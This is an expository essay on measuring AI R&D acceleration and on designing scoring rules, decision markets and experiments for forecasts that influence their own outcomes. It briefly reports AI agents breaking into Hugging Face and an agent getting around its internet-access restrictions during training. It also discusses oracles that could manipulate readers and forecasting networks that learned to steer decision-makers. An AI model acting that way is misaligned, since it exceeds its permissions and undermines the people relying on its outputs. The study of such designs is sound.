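Research at AI companies differs from maintaining open-source software, and most of the evidence about it comes from the companies themselves. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision, had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. These figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Despite the rise, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress at that time.

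The two findings are compatible. If the 26% were a share of working time, and Claude did that work instantly, the speed-up would be only 1/0.74, or about 1.35. But the index measures who leads the work, not how much time AI saves, and it leaves out AI's help with the other 74%.

Less than two months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a higher estimate. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast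 since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration in AI progress to AI itself. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase and other changes for 0.2. Those other changes probably played a larger part in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, didn't cause the acceleration.

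*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives two of METR's own reasons why the figure might be too high: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in 2023–2025 may have been unusually slow.

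Estimates of the acceleration also depend on whether they include unreleased models. Anthropic had estimated it at 1.7 in its documentation for Haiku 5.5, and METR got a higher number by adding newer internal models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise kept the same pace. Outside forecasters see only those models, so they may recognize an acceleration months late.

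Anthropic's employees gave much larger numbers. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they said in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive, double the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. By Amdahl's law, a twelvefold gain on 55% of the work and none on the rest would double the overall pace. The polls and the index could therefore both be roughly right if employees were thinking mainly of the tasks that AI does well. METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

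Such measurements affect decisions. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of mid-July 2026 had already crossed this threshold, but agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

OpenAI's figures mostly measure how much AI its researchers use. Willison (2026) describes a company chart on which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. The spending shows that researchers find the agents worth using, but it doesn't measure how much more they discover.

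Tests of AI working alone suggest that its contributions were still small in mid-2026. METR based one such test, described by The Decoder, on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Participants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1% took a person about 16 hours, or $2,500. Six AI models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, started from an already highly optimized version and made only small improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks the apples within its reach. It can pick many apples in the first hour, but that is a poor guide to how many it will pick the next day.

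### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress could keep accelerating even if outside inputs, such as researchers and computing power, stopped growing. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*. In their model it depends on a loop with three steps:

1. Better algorithms make models more capable. An algorithmic gain of 1% (the same capability for about 1% less training compute) raises a model's ECI score by about 0.065 points.
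2. More capable models add to research effort. Each extra ECI point raises effective effort by some percentage x, which nobody has measured well.
3. More research effort improves algorithms. In recent years both have roughly tripled annually, so the model assumes that 1% more effort eventually brings a further 1% gain.

The strength of the loop is the product of the three responses, 6.5 × x × 1. If this product is above 1, each gain leads to a larger one and progress accelerates by itself. The product is above 1 when x is above 1/6.5, or about 15% per point.

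To estimate x, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If AI gave engineers no help at the start and made them four times as productive by the end, as Anthropic's staff reported in a survey, then x is 4^(1/16) − 1, or about 9%. The loop's strength is then about 0.59, well below 1. For x to reach 15%, AI would have had to make engineers more than nine times as productive over the same 16 points.

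A feedback loop below 1 can still make progress much faster. At 0.59, a gain of 1% leads to another 0.59%, then 0.35%, and so on, for a total of 1%/(1 − 0.59), or about 2.4%. The same sum turned μ into μ/(1 − ε) in the example of the funder's forecasts. If outside research effort grows steadily and training compute stays the same, algorithms eventually improve about 2.4 times as fast as they would without the feedback. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has doubled is therefore compatible with feedback that would fade if the company stopped adding people and chips.

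The 9% estimate of x could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and if productivity only doubled, x would be 4.4%. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI became more useful, and they believe x is rising. If the first 12 points doubled productivity and the last four doubled it again, each of those last four points would have raised it by 19%, which is already above the threshold. Deciding between these cases would require measuring research output with successive models. METR tried something close to this in its November pilot.

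The second number in the loop, 6.5, is also open to challenge. It comes from the relationship between training compute and ECI scores, and it applies to algorithms only if an algorithmic improvement works like extra compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence from Gundlach and colleagues that many improvements help mainly in very large training runs. If so, automated researchers could find better algorithms faster than companies could build the data centres needed to benefit from them.

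A shortage of computing power for experiments or of high-quality data could also slow progress, even if AI supplies more ideas. AI might improve quickly at research tasks with a clear score but remain weak at the judgment behind major breakthroughs. However, more capable models also bring in revenue that pays for more chips, and the 15% calculation leaves out this feedback loop.

In July, two of the paper's authors wrote in a note for METR (2026) that none of the evidence for bottlenecks seemed overwhelming to them and that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR's November assessment somewhat supports their view. It found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress at Anthropic within twelve months, but the assessors changed their minds about this several times and aren't confident.

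Others expect the feedback to strengthen quickly. Mowshowitz cites Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and almost fully automates it by the end of that year. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. The apple-picking model is a reason to doubt Todd's extrapolation, since the tasks that Claude doesn't yet lead are probably harder. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, even full automation wouldn't guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, because the difficulty of finding new ideas could grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

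But the sceptics' forecasts have done badly so far. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Those misses are a good reason to take faster feedback seriously, but they don't show that the loop has passed 1, because the pace can double without that.

### Forecasts, incidents and pauses

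Publishing a forecast of AI progress can change how fast AI progresses. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies' budgets depend more on investors' expectations than on current revenue. A credible forecast of rapid progress could therefore help bring that progress about by attracting money for more chips and researchers. It could also turn out wrong because it persuaded governments or companies to slow down.

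Publishing measurements of AI research can also change that research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the public version of the November assessment, saying that the evidence could accelerate other developers. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also cites commercial sensitivity and says the details might have given others a roadmap. Outsiders now have to trust METR's judgment about how strong the feedback is, and McCandlish accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to check.

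Forecasts played some part in the calls to slow down. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* presented evidence that AI was speeding up the company's research and called for a verifiable way to slow or pause AI development worldwide. It appeared a month before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, so the attack can't have prompted the call. Anthropic argued against a pause by one company alone, because it would only change who leads.

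It is less clear why Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote his essay of 12 September urging the whole industry to slow down. The Indian Express presents it as a response to that summer's hacking incidents. But Amodei also had access to Anthropic's internal data on acceleration, and he might have written something similar without the incidents. The published version of METR's assessment can't have prompted the essay, because it came out eight weeks later.

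OpenAI's pauses followed incidents more directly. Axios reported in August 2026 that after the Hugging Face attack, the company had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September the Press Trust of India reported a wider pause, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. One case looks more like a response to a forecast. Reuters reported in August that OpenAI had paused some internal work on its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that the model would reach a "critical" level of capability. But the attack a few weeks earlier had probably made the company more cautious.

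Nobody could identify the effect of such a pause from a trend line. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a complete two-week stop leaves it about 8% below the trend. This shortfall is about as large as the gap between steady and accelerating progress after two doublings, so a short pause could hide the early signs of stronger feedback.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, deals with this by making its dates conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that AI automates AI research by 2029 if nobody slows it down, a 20% chance if somebody does, and a 40% chance of a slowdown. The overall probability is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20%, or 38%. If publishing the forecast alarms people enough to raise the chance of a slowdown to 70%, the overall probability falls to 29%. The 50% and 20% estimates stay the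 same, so readers can still use them while debating what to do.

The condition doesn't remove every effect of publication, because forecasts can still attract investment, and it isn't clear whether "technically feasible" progress includes what that extra money could buy. Readers who want to know what will happen also need the probability of a slowdown, which is the number that a widely read forecast is most likely to change. If the slowdown comes, nobody will find out whether the 50% was right, so such forecasts are hard to score.

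## Scoring rules and conditional forecasts

If a funder pays forecasters a flat fee, they have no reason to take much care. If their pay depends on accuracy, the payment rule should make an honest forecast the most profitable one, and some natural rules don't. Suppose a forecaster thinks a project has a 70% chance of success and loses a dollar for every percentage point between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 100% for success and 0% for failure. Reporting 70% costs $42 on average and reporting 100% costs $30, so the forecaster will exaggerate.

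Squared error doesn't have this problem. If the forecaster believes an event has probability q and reports p, the expected squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first part is zero if the report is honest and positive otherwise. The second part measures how uncertain the event is, and the report doesn't affect it. A scoring rule is *proper* if an honest report always gets the best expected score, and *strictly proper* if every other report does worse. Squared error is strictly proper. So is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

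### When the forecaster can influence the event

If the forecast influences the event, q becomes R(p), and the expected squared error becomes (p − R(p))² + R(p)(1 − R(p)). The forecaster can now reduce the second term by making the event more predictable, which may lower the expected error even if it requires a somewhat dishonest report.

For example, suppose a topic's chance of doubling in size is R(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p when the published forecast is p. An honest forecaster would report the fixed point, 1/3, where the forecast equals the resulting chance. But the expected squared error simplifies to 0.2 + 0.2p², which is lowest at p = 0. A report of 1/3 has an expected error of 0.222, all of it due to uncertainty about the event. A report of 0 adds 0.04 because it differs from the true chance of 0.2, but it reduces the error due to uncertainty to 0.16, for a total of 0.20. So a forecaster who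 wants the best expected score will report 0, knowing that the true chance is 20%.

The logarithmic score rules out a report of 0, because the penalty would be infinite if the topic doubled. The best report is then about 18%, and the topic doubles about 27% of the time.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that the problem affects every strictly proper rule. For each rule, there is a response with a slope below 1 and a single fixed point at which the forecaster would rather report something else. Under mild assumptions about which responses are likely, a report strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never both the best report and a fixed point. With squared error, this is because moving the report slightly away from a fixed point p changes the expected error at a rate of R′(p)(1 − 2p), where R′ is the slope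 of R. This rate is zero only if the forecast has no influence there or the fixed point is exactly 50%.

They also prove limits on how dishonest the best report can be. For squared error and a yes-or-no event, let L be the steepest slope of R. The best report p differs from the resulting probability by at most L × |p − ½|. If L is below 1, p differs from the fixed point by at most L/(1 − L) × |p − ½|. In the example, L is 0.4 and p is 0, so the limits are 0.2 and 1/3, and the actual differences equal these limits.

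In simulations with linear responses, the worst gap between the report and the resulting probability peaked at 25 percentage points at a slope of 0.5 and shrank at higher slopes, where events increasingly follow the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random responses for events with five possible outcomes. The average distance between the reported and resulting probabilities was 0.10, about the same as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another.

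For yes-or-no events, a different scoring rule can make the gap as small as the funder likes, if the funder knows a limit on the slope. One such rule pays e^(Kp)(1 + K(y − p)), where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The gap is then R′(p)/K. With K = 40, the forecaster in the example reports 35% and the topic doubles 34% of the time. But a one-point misreport costs the forecaster about 800,000 times as much when the true probability is 67% as when it is 33%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the cost of a misreport varies enormously under every rule with a small enough gap. If the event has three or more possible outcomes, such as a topic growing, shrinking or staying the same size, no proper rule can make the gap arbitrarily small.

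A prediction market with many small traders does better because each trader barely moves the price and so gains little by trying to steer the event. As a result, the price ends up close to a fixed point.

These results assume that the forecaster knows R, which nobody has measured for a research field. A human forecaster would struggle to exploit it deliberately. But Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, points out that selection, for instance through economic competition, can have the same effect. If several firms sell topic forecasts, a firm whose forecasts happen to make topics more predictable will build a better record and attract more customers, even if nobody intends it.

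### Forecasts that depend on a decision

Making a forecast conditional can remove its influence on the event. For example, no single forecast could be right when the funder rescued every topic with a forecast share below 20%. But a forecaster can publish two numbers, "30% with the rescue programme and 10% without", and both are right whatever the funder does.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that, for this to work, the forecast must affect the outcome only through the decision named in the condition. If students also switch topics because of the forecasts, the shares with and without the programme can change too, and a correct pair of forecasts may not exist.

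A vague condition can cause the same problem. Hudson's example is a professor who asks which restaurant she would enjoy most. If she hears that she won't enjoy a restaurant, she may order something cheap there and enjoy it less. Similarly, "if we fund project A" doesn't specify how much staff time the funder will give the project, and a discouraging forecast might lead the funder to give less.

### Steering the funder to a predictable project

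Even when a correct conditional forecast exists, the forecaster may not want to report it. Suppose a funder can support one of two projects. Project A would succeed with probability 0.5 and project B with probability 0.1. The funder asks for both probabilities, funds the project with the higher forecast, and scores that forecast as 1 − (p − y)², where higher is better. The other project never runs, so its forecast gets no score.

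If the forecaster is honest, the funder picks A, and the expected score is 0.75. If the forecaster reports 5% for A and 10% for B, the funder picks B, and the expected score is 0.91, but the funder's chance of a success falls from 50% to 10%. The funder could not detect this from its records, because over many such decisions the projects with a 10% forecast would succeed 10% of the time.

In 2010, the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that if a funder always picks the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that the funder picks the best option. Boeken and colleagues add that if the decision can depend on the forecasts in any way, ordinary scoring rules can't even guarantee an honest forecast for the option the funder picks.

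One solution is to pay the forecaster for success as well as accuracy. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, study experts who recommend an action and predict its outcome. If the funder pays one unit when the funded project succeeds, the forecaster wants A funded too. But any pair of forecasts that puts A ahead of B earns the same, so the forecasts may still be inaccurate. Boeken and colleagues fix this by adding a small accuracy bonus. With a bonus of 0.1 × (1 − squared error), an honest forecaster earns 0.5 + 0.075 = 0.575 on average, while one who understates A's chances to get B funded earns 0.1 + 0.091 = 0.191. The bonus has to be smaller than the difference in value between the options, or the forecaster could again earn more by steering the funder to the worse project.

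The funder must also be able to say in advance what success is worth. That is easy for a material that either conducts electricity or doesn't, but much harder for a new research question whose value people will dispute for years.

Boeken and colleagues also propose scoring only the gap between the forecast and the actual success rate, so that the forecaster gets no credit for choosing predictable projects. If n similar projects share a forecast f and a fraction s of them succeed, the score is

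(s − f)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1),

where lower is better. The subtraction removes the part of the error that comes from chance. An honest forecaster's average score is zero whether the funder picks projects like A or projects like B. The same score would solve the earlier problem of the topic that might double, because its average is lowest at the fixed point of 1/3. But the funder needs at least two comparable outcomes for each forecast, and many more to keep chance from dominating the payments. And although a forecaster no longer gains by talking A down, doing so costs nothing either.

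Forecasters may also care which project wins, since the people who know most about two proposals are often colleagues or rivals of the applicants. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules for experts with a stake in the decision. These rules compensate experts when the decision goes against their interests, as Chen, Kash and colleagues explain in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (2014). But the rules assume that the decision doesn't affect the event being forecast, which isn't true of a project that needs the funding to go ahead.

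### Giving every project some chance

The economist Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets* in 1999. The decision-maker opens a separate market for each option, where traders bet on what will happen if that option is chosen. After choosing an option, the decision-maker cancels the bets on the other options.

Traders can also manipulate these markets to change the decision. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, describes a manager choosing between two software developers. Market prices put developer A's chance of finishing on time at 60% and developer B's at 80%. A trader who believes the true figures are 70% and 80% can earn money only by correcting A's price, but the manager will cancel those bets if B gets the job. So the trader pushes B's price below 70%, the manager hires A, and the trader can profit from the bets on A. The manager cancels the false bets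 against B, so they cost the trader nothing.

Chen and colleagues restore honesty in two steps:

1. The decision-maker gives every option a at least some chance dₐ of being chosen, and then picks one at random with those probabilities.
2. The decision-maker divides the score for the chosen option by dₐ.

If the score is divided by dₐ, the option's chance of being chosen, each option adds dₐ × score/dₐ to the forecaster's expected pay. The two dₐ terms cancel, so the forecaster expects to earn the sum of the scores for all options, as if every project were going to run, and gains nothing by changing any project's chance of being chosen.

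Suppose the funder in the earlier example gives the project with the better forecast a 90% chance of funding and the other a 10% chance. An honest forecaster expects a score of 0.75 for A and 0.91 for B, a total of 1.66. Reporting 5% for A lowers A's expected score to about 0.55 and the total to about 1.46. If the scores were not divided by each project's chance of funding, the same false report would still raise the expected total, from 0.77 to 0.87.

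Every project needs some chance of being chosen. If a project has none, two forecasters who disagree only about that project expect the same pay from any given report, so no rule can make both of them strictly prefer to report honestly.

Keeping forecasters honest this way lowers the funder's chance of a success from 50% to 46% in the example, because B sometimes gets the money. Reducing B's chance of funding to 1% would nearly eliminate this loss, but the funder would then have to multiply B's score by 100 whenever B was chosen. If the basic score is worth up to $1,000, the funder must be ready to pay $100,000. The average payment stays the same, but the largest possible payment grows without limit as B's chance of funding approaches zero.

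Chen and colleagues therefore calculate the smallest chance of being funded that a budget allows, which is the largest basic payment divided by the budget. With a basic payment of up to $1,000 and a budget of $20,000, every project needs at least a 5% chance. With ten proposals, the best one can have a 55% chance. With twenty, each gets exactly 5%, so the funder is choosing by pure lottery.

The funder must also follow through when the draw picks a bad project. Chen and colleagues doubt that a manager would hire the slower developer, and forecasters who share that doubt again have a reason to lie. Public research funders may find it easier to commit, since they can defend a lottery among proposals near the cutoff as fair. Random selection would also let them observe the outcomes of some projects they would otherwise have rejected.

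*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes avoiding the lottery by asking experts to forecast a proxy that the funder can observe for every option. For example, a funder could pay for a small pilot experiment on each proposal, score the forecasts of the pilots' results, and then fund the proposal with the best predicted result. Every forecast gets a score, whichever proposal the funder chooses. But the forecasts are only useful if the pilots are a good guide to the full projects.

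### Why a conditional price may not show a decision's effect

Even honest traders can set prices that mislead a funder. A price conditional on funding estimates the outcome in cases where the funder pays, and those cases may differ from the others in ways the funding did not cause.

Suppose a topic has a 50% chance of a breakthrough this spring. It will account for 8% of the field's papers if the breakthrough happens and 4% if it doesn't. The funder will support the topic only if the breakthrough happens, and the support will add no papers. Market prices should then put the topic's share at 8% with support and 4% without it. Both prices are correct, but anyone who reads the difference as the effect of funding will wrongly conclude that funding doubles the topic's share.

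Boeken and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that nothing influences both the decision and the outcome, so a conditional forecast also predicts the effect of the decision. The AI timelines that assume nobody slows progress down can go wrong in the same way. Governments are less likely to intervene if AI advances slowly, so a forecaster who takes the condition literally should give later dates than one who imagines the actual world without intervention.

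The issue matters most for *futarchy*, Hanson's proposal that governments adopt a policy when decision markets predict that it would improve an agreed measure of welfare. Critics object that the markets estimate how well things go when the government adopts a policy, rather than how much good the policy does. If governments tend to adopt expensive policies in good times, those policies will look better than they are.

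Defenders can reasonably reply that, in an ideal market, the bias arises only when the decision-maker acts on something the prices don't reflect. If the government mechanically follows closing prices that already include everything the traders know, its decision adds no information. In a real market, however, each trader knows that a bet on a policy will count only if the other traders end up favouring it, perhaps because they know something. A careful trader will therefore bid more than the policy seems worth on their own information. Research funders are also unlikely to follow prices mechanically, since they have referees' reports and budget plans that traders never see.

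A lottery would remove the bias even then. The funder could decide one case in twenty at random and cancel all bets in the other nineteen. In the random cases, funding has no connection with the breakthrough, so traders would predict 6% with or without it and the funder would see that its money has no effect. But traders would do research and tie up money for bets that are usually cancelled, so fewer people might take part. The random draws that Chen and colleagues propose also remove the bias, provided that the chances depend only on the forecasts.

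### Forecasts that nobody reads

Another approach is to reward a forecast only when nobody has read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed this for an *oracle*, an AI system that only answers questions. They worried that a very capable oracle would choose answers that manipulated its readers. Their *counterfactual oracle* works as follows:

1. The oracle gives its answer before anyone knows whether people will see it.
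2. With a small probability, a random event hides the answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome, scores the answer with a proper rule and pays the reward.
3. Otherwise the oracle shuts down with no reward, and then people read the answer.

The oracle can earn a reward only in the hidden cases, where its answer can't influence anyone. So it does best by honestly forecasting what would happen if nobody read its answer. In the example where R(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p, suppose the topic would have a 25% chance of doubling if no forecast appeared. The oracle would report 25%, and once people read that, the chance would rise to 30%.

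Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero when its forecasts were hidden, but when people read them, the true profit was 30% above the forecast. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true, but the training did not steer the network toward it.

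The design therefore suits a funder who wants to know which topics would be neglected without help, but not one who wants to know how large a topic will actually be. It also requires secure automatic scoring and someone who can observe the outcome when the forecast is hidden. If the question is whether a treatment works, someone has to test the treatment without having seen the forecast. Nobody may ask a second oracle the same question after the first answer is hidden, or the first oracle will be predicting what happens after people have read the second one's answer. The operators of the topic table couldn't just hide a few topics at random, because the forecasts for the other topics would still draw researchers towards or away from the hidden ones. They would need to hide the whole table in some years and wait for the outcomes from those years before scoring it.

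In a later version, from *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), the system hides answers only inside its planning model. This wastes no answers, but the system then depends on its model of a world in which nobody reads them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggest a way to choose research projects. The funder gives the oracle a list, funds the project it picks and another chosen at random, and rewards the oracle according to how much better its pick turned out. The judgment can be entirely subjective, so this could work where no clear measure of success exists. But people know which project the oracle picked. If they give that project more attention or judge it more kindly, the oracle can earn a reward by picking projects that benefit most from being picked.

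### Forecasters who compete

In Hudson's solution, the funder asks two or more forecasters about every option and pays each of them the difference between their own score and the average score of the others. This requires no lottery or hidden forecasts. The payments add up to zero, apart from any fixed fee. If the funder chooses a more predictable project, everyone's score rises equally, so nobody's pay changes.

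Suppose two forecasters assess projects A and B from the earlier example, and the funder uses the more favourable forecast for each project. If both are honest, the funder picks A and each forecaster expects a score of zero. If only one reports 5% for A, the funder still picks A because of the other's 50%, and the one who reported 5% expects to lose about 0.20. If both report 5%, the funder picks B, but either could expect to gain about 0.20 by reporting 50% for A instead. A forecaster who gets B funded by reporting 90% for it expects to lose 0.64. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the funder picks the best option and receives honest forecasts for it. He also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this.

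The proof assumes that the forecasters know the true probabilities, and the result can fail when they don't. Suppose two forecasters know that A's chance is 50%, but only the first knows that B's is 10%. The second believes it is 30%. The funder averages their forecasts. If the first forecaster is honest, the funder picks A and nobody earns anything. If she instead reports 0% for A and 21% for B, the averages are 25% and 25.5%, and the funder picks B. Her forecast for B is still closer to the true probability than her rival's, so she expects to gain about 0.03.

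Going by the more favourable forecast would defeat that trick, but it would let an overly optimistic forecaster determine the funder's choice. If the second forecaster believed that B had a 60% chance and said so, the funder would pick B even if the first forecaster was honest about both projects. The first could prevent this only by claiming that A's chance was above 60%, and she would earn more by letting the funder choose B, because her rival's forecast for B is badly wrong. Hudson also notes that funders may not want to discard half of the forecasts they paid for.

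Zero-sum pay doesn't protect against shared outside interests either. Two forecasters who both want B funded could agree to forecast worse results for A than they expect, and neither would lose pay if both kept to the agreement. A funder could make this harder by choosing forecasters from rival groups and keeping their identities secret from each other.

So far the evidence that competition works in practice comes from a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Hudson trained neural networks to predict the outcomes for a simulated decision-maker, with training that accounted for how the forecasts affected the decision. Networks trained on their own accuracy learned to steer the decision-maker towards predictable actions. They became accurate about the chosen actions but less accurate overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, both accuracy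 and results kept improving, even when the competing forecasts came from slightly different versions of the same network. Zero-sum training also reduced steering in networks that had already learned it. Hudson suggests testing more complex environments next, especially ones with real data.

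## Experiments that measure a forecast's effect on research

To correct a forecast for its own influence, operators need at least the slope of the response function R, which nobody has measured for a research field. They can't infer it from a tool's accuracy after release, because a forecast can score well either because it anticipated where research was heading or because researchers followed it. Operators often can't estimate the slope from their own records of each topic's features, published forecast and later share either, however many years those records cover.

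### Why logs are often not enough

Suppose a tool forecasts that each topic's share will be 1.2 times last year's share, x, so p = 1.2x. There are at least two possible accounts of the actual share, y:

- Nobody reads the table, and y = 1.2x.
- Readers follow the table, and y = 0.6x + 0.5p.

Since p = 1.2x, the second rule also gives y = 1.2x. A topic that had 5% last year gets a forecast of 6% and ends at 6% under either rule, so data on more topics would not help tell the rules apart. The rules give different results only if the operators change the model. If a new version used p = 1.4x, the same topic would get a forecast of 7%. The topic would still end at 6% if nobody read the table, but at 6.5% if readers followed it.

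*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* shows that this problem is general. The quantity the operators want is

M(x, p) = E[Y | X = x, do(p)],

which is the average outcome for a topic with features x if the operators set its forecast to p. When the forecast is a fixed function of the features, the records contain only one p for each x. Without further assumptions, they can't show what any other p would have done.

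The paper gives three conditions under which analysts can recover M from records. The simplest is that forecasts vary randomly. If two topics with the same features get different forecasts by chance, any systematic difference in their outcomes must come from the forecasts. Some organizations already add random noise to their predictions to protect people's privacy, and this noise would meet the condition. The records cover only forecasts that had some chance of appearing, so if the noise never exceeds two percentage points, analysts can't use them to learn what a ten-point change would do.

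Analysts can also measure a forecast's effect when the forecast is discrete. For example, the operators might label a topic "rising" if the model predicts growth above 10%. Topics with predicted growth of 9.9% and 10.1% are almost identical, but only the second gets the label. If actual growth jumps at the cutoff, the label probably caused the jump, unless something else changes there too, such as a funder's own 10% rule. This comparison gives the label's effect only near the cutoff. To extend it to all topics, analysts have to assume that the effects of the label and the topic's features add together.

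The remaining condition is that the forecasting model is more complex than the direct relationship between features and outcomes. For example, suppose the forecast is p = x + 2x², and analysts know that the features' direct effect is a straight line. If the outcomes follow y = x + x², the x² term must come from the forecast, which implies that the outcome rises by 0.5 for each one-unit rise in the forecast. This condition is the riskiest for research forecasts because a model trained to predict topic growth will probably curve where growth itself curves, and analysts would then mistake the natural curve for the forecast's influence.

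The paper tested these conditions in simulations that combined census records with an invented reaction to predictions. When the predictions were a fixed linear function of the features, which violates the conditions, giving a second model those predictions as an extra input made it noticeably worse at predicting outcomes under a new prediction rule. The model had attributed all of the features' effects to the predictions. When the predictions were noisy, nonlinear or rounded, the extra input let the second model do as well as one trained on data from the new rule.

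All of these methods require a record of what people were shown. An archived copy is enough for a public table, but if a chatbot suggests different topics to different researchers, someone has to log every suggestion. Few benchmark datasets include such logs.

### Shifting the forecasts at random

Operators can create the randomness themselves. Suppose a field has 20 large topics, each with an honest forecast of about 4%.

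1. The operators pick ten topics at random and add 0.02 to their displayed forecasts, which become about 6%.
2. They subtract 0.02 from the other ten, which become about 2%.
3. They publish the table and keep a record of both the honest and the displayed numbers.
4. When the papers are out, they compare the average shares of the two groups.

If outcomes average 5% for topics whose forecasts were raised and 3% for topics whose forecasts were lowered, a 0.04 difference in forecasts has produced a 0.02 difference in outcomes. The response slope is 0.02/0.04 = 0.5. The operators can use this slope and the outcome of a single published forecast to solve for the fixed point as before.

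The slope is an average, so it could hide topics that readers flock to and topics they avoid. It may also hold only for small changes. In *Formalizing questions about feedback loops from model predictions*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica points out that people may stop trusting a model when an update noticeably conflicts with their expectations. A slope measured with shifts of two percentage points wouldn't predict that. Smaller topics also need smaller shifts. In a table of two hundred topics, the average share is 0.5%, so subtracting two percentage points would make most forecasts negative.

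### Noise and slow publication

Topics also grow and shrink for reasons unrelated to the table. If these swings have a standard deviation of σ, and the operators shift n topics up or down by d, the standard error of the slope is about

σ/(d√n).

With swings of one percentage point, shifts of two points and 20 topics, the standard error is 0.11, so the 95% interval for a slope of 0.5 is roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Halving the shift doubles the standard error, and the operators would need four times as many topics to compensate. To measure a weaker response, such as a slope of 0.05, with the same relative precision, they would need a hundred times as many topics.

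If only a fifth of the field reconsiders its topics each year, as in the earlier example of a lag, the difference between the groups after one year is 0.004 instead of 0.02. That is smaller than its standard error. To measure it with the same relative precision, the operators would need 500 large topics instead of 20, and no field has that many.

They could keep each topic in the same group for several years, with the same gap between the displayed forecasts. After five years, the difference would reach about 0.013. But if the ordinary swings add up from year to year, the uncertainty more than doubles in that time. Thesis registrations and grant applications would show a response sooner than papers, though some of those projects will never produce one.

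### Showing some forecasts and sealing the rest

The main objection to randomly shifting forecasts is that the operators would publish numbers they believe to be wrong. A student might spend four years on a topic because of a random change to a forecast. *Anticipating Performativity* raises a similar concern about lending, where random predictions would mean random interest rates.

The operators could announce that the table contains small random shifts, but readers might then trust it less, and the experiment would measure their response to a table they distrusted. The operators could instead choose at random between two models with equally good records. If one model forecasts 5% and the other 6%, the operators can honestly publish either, but they learn nothing about topics on which the models agree.

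A simpler alternative is the earlier idea of publishing a random half of the honest forecasts and keeping the rest secret. A careful version has four steps:

1. Make a forecast for every topic, and pair topics with similar forecasts and histories.
2. Toss a coin to decide which forecast in each pair to publish.
3. Seal the others by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint, as Gracia did with lists of biomedical topics, and fix the rule for counting papers.
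4. After a set period, open the sealed forecasts and compare the outcomes within each pair.

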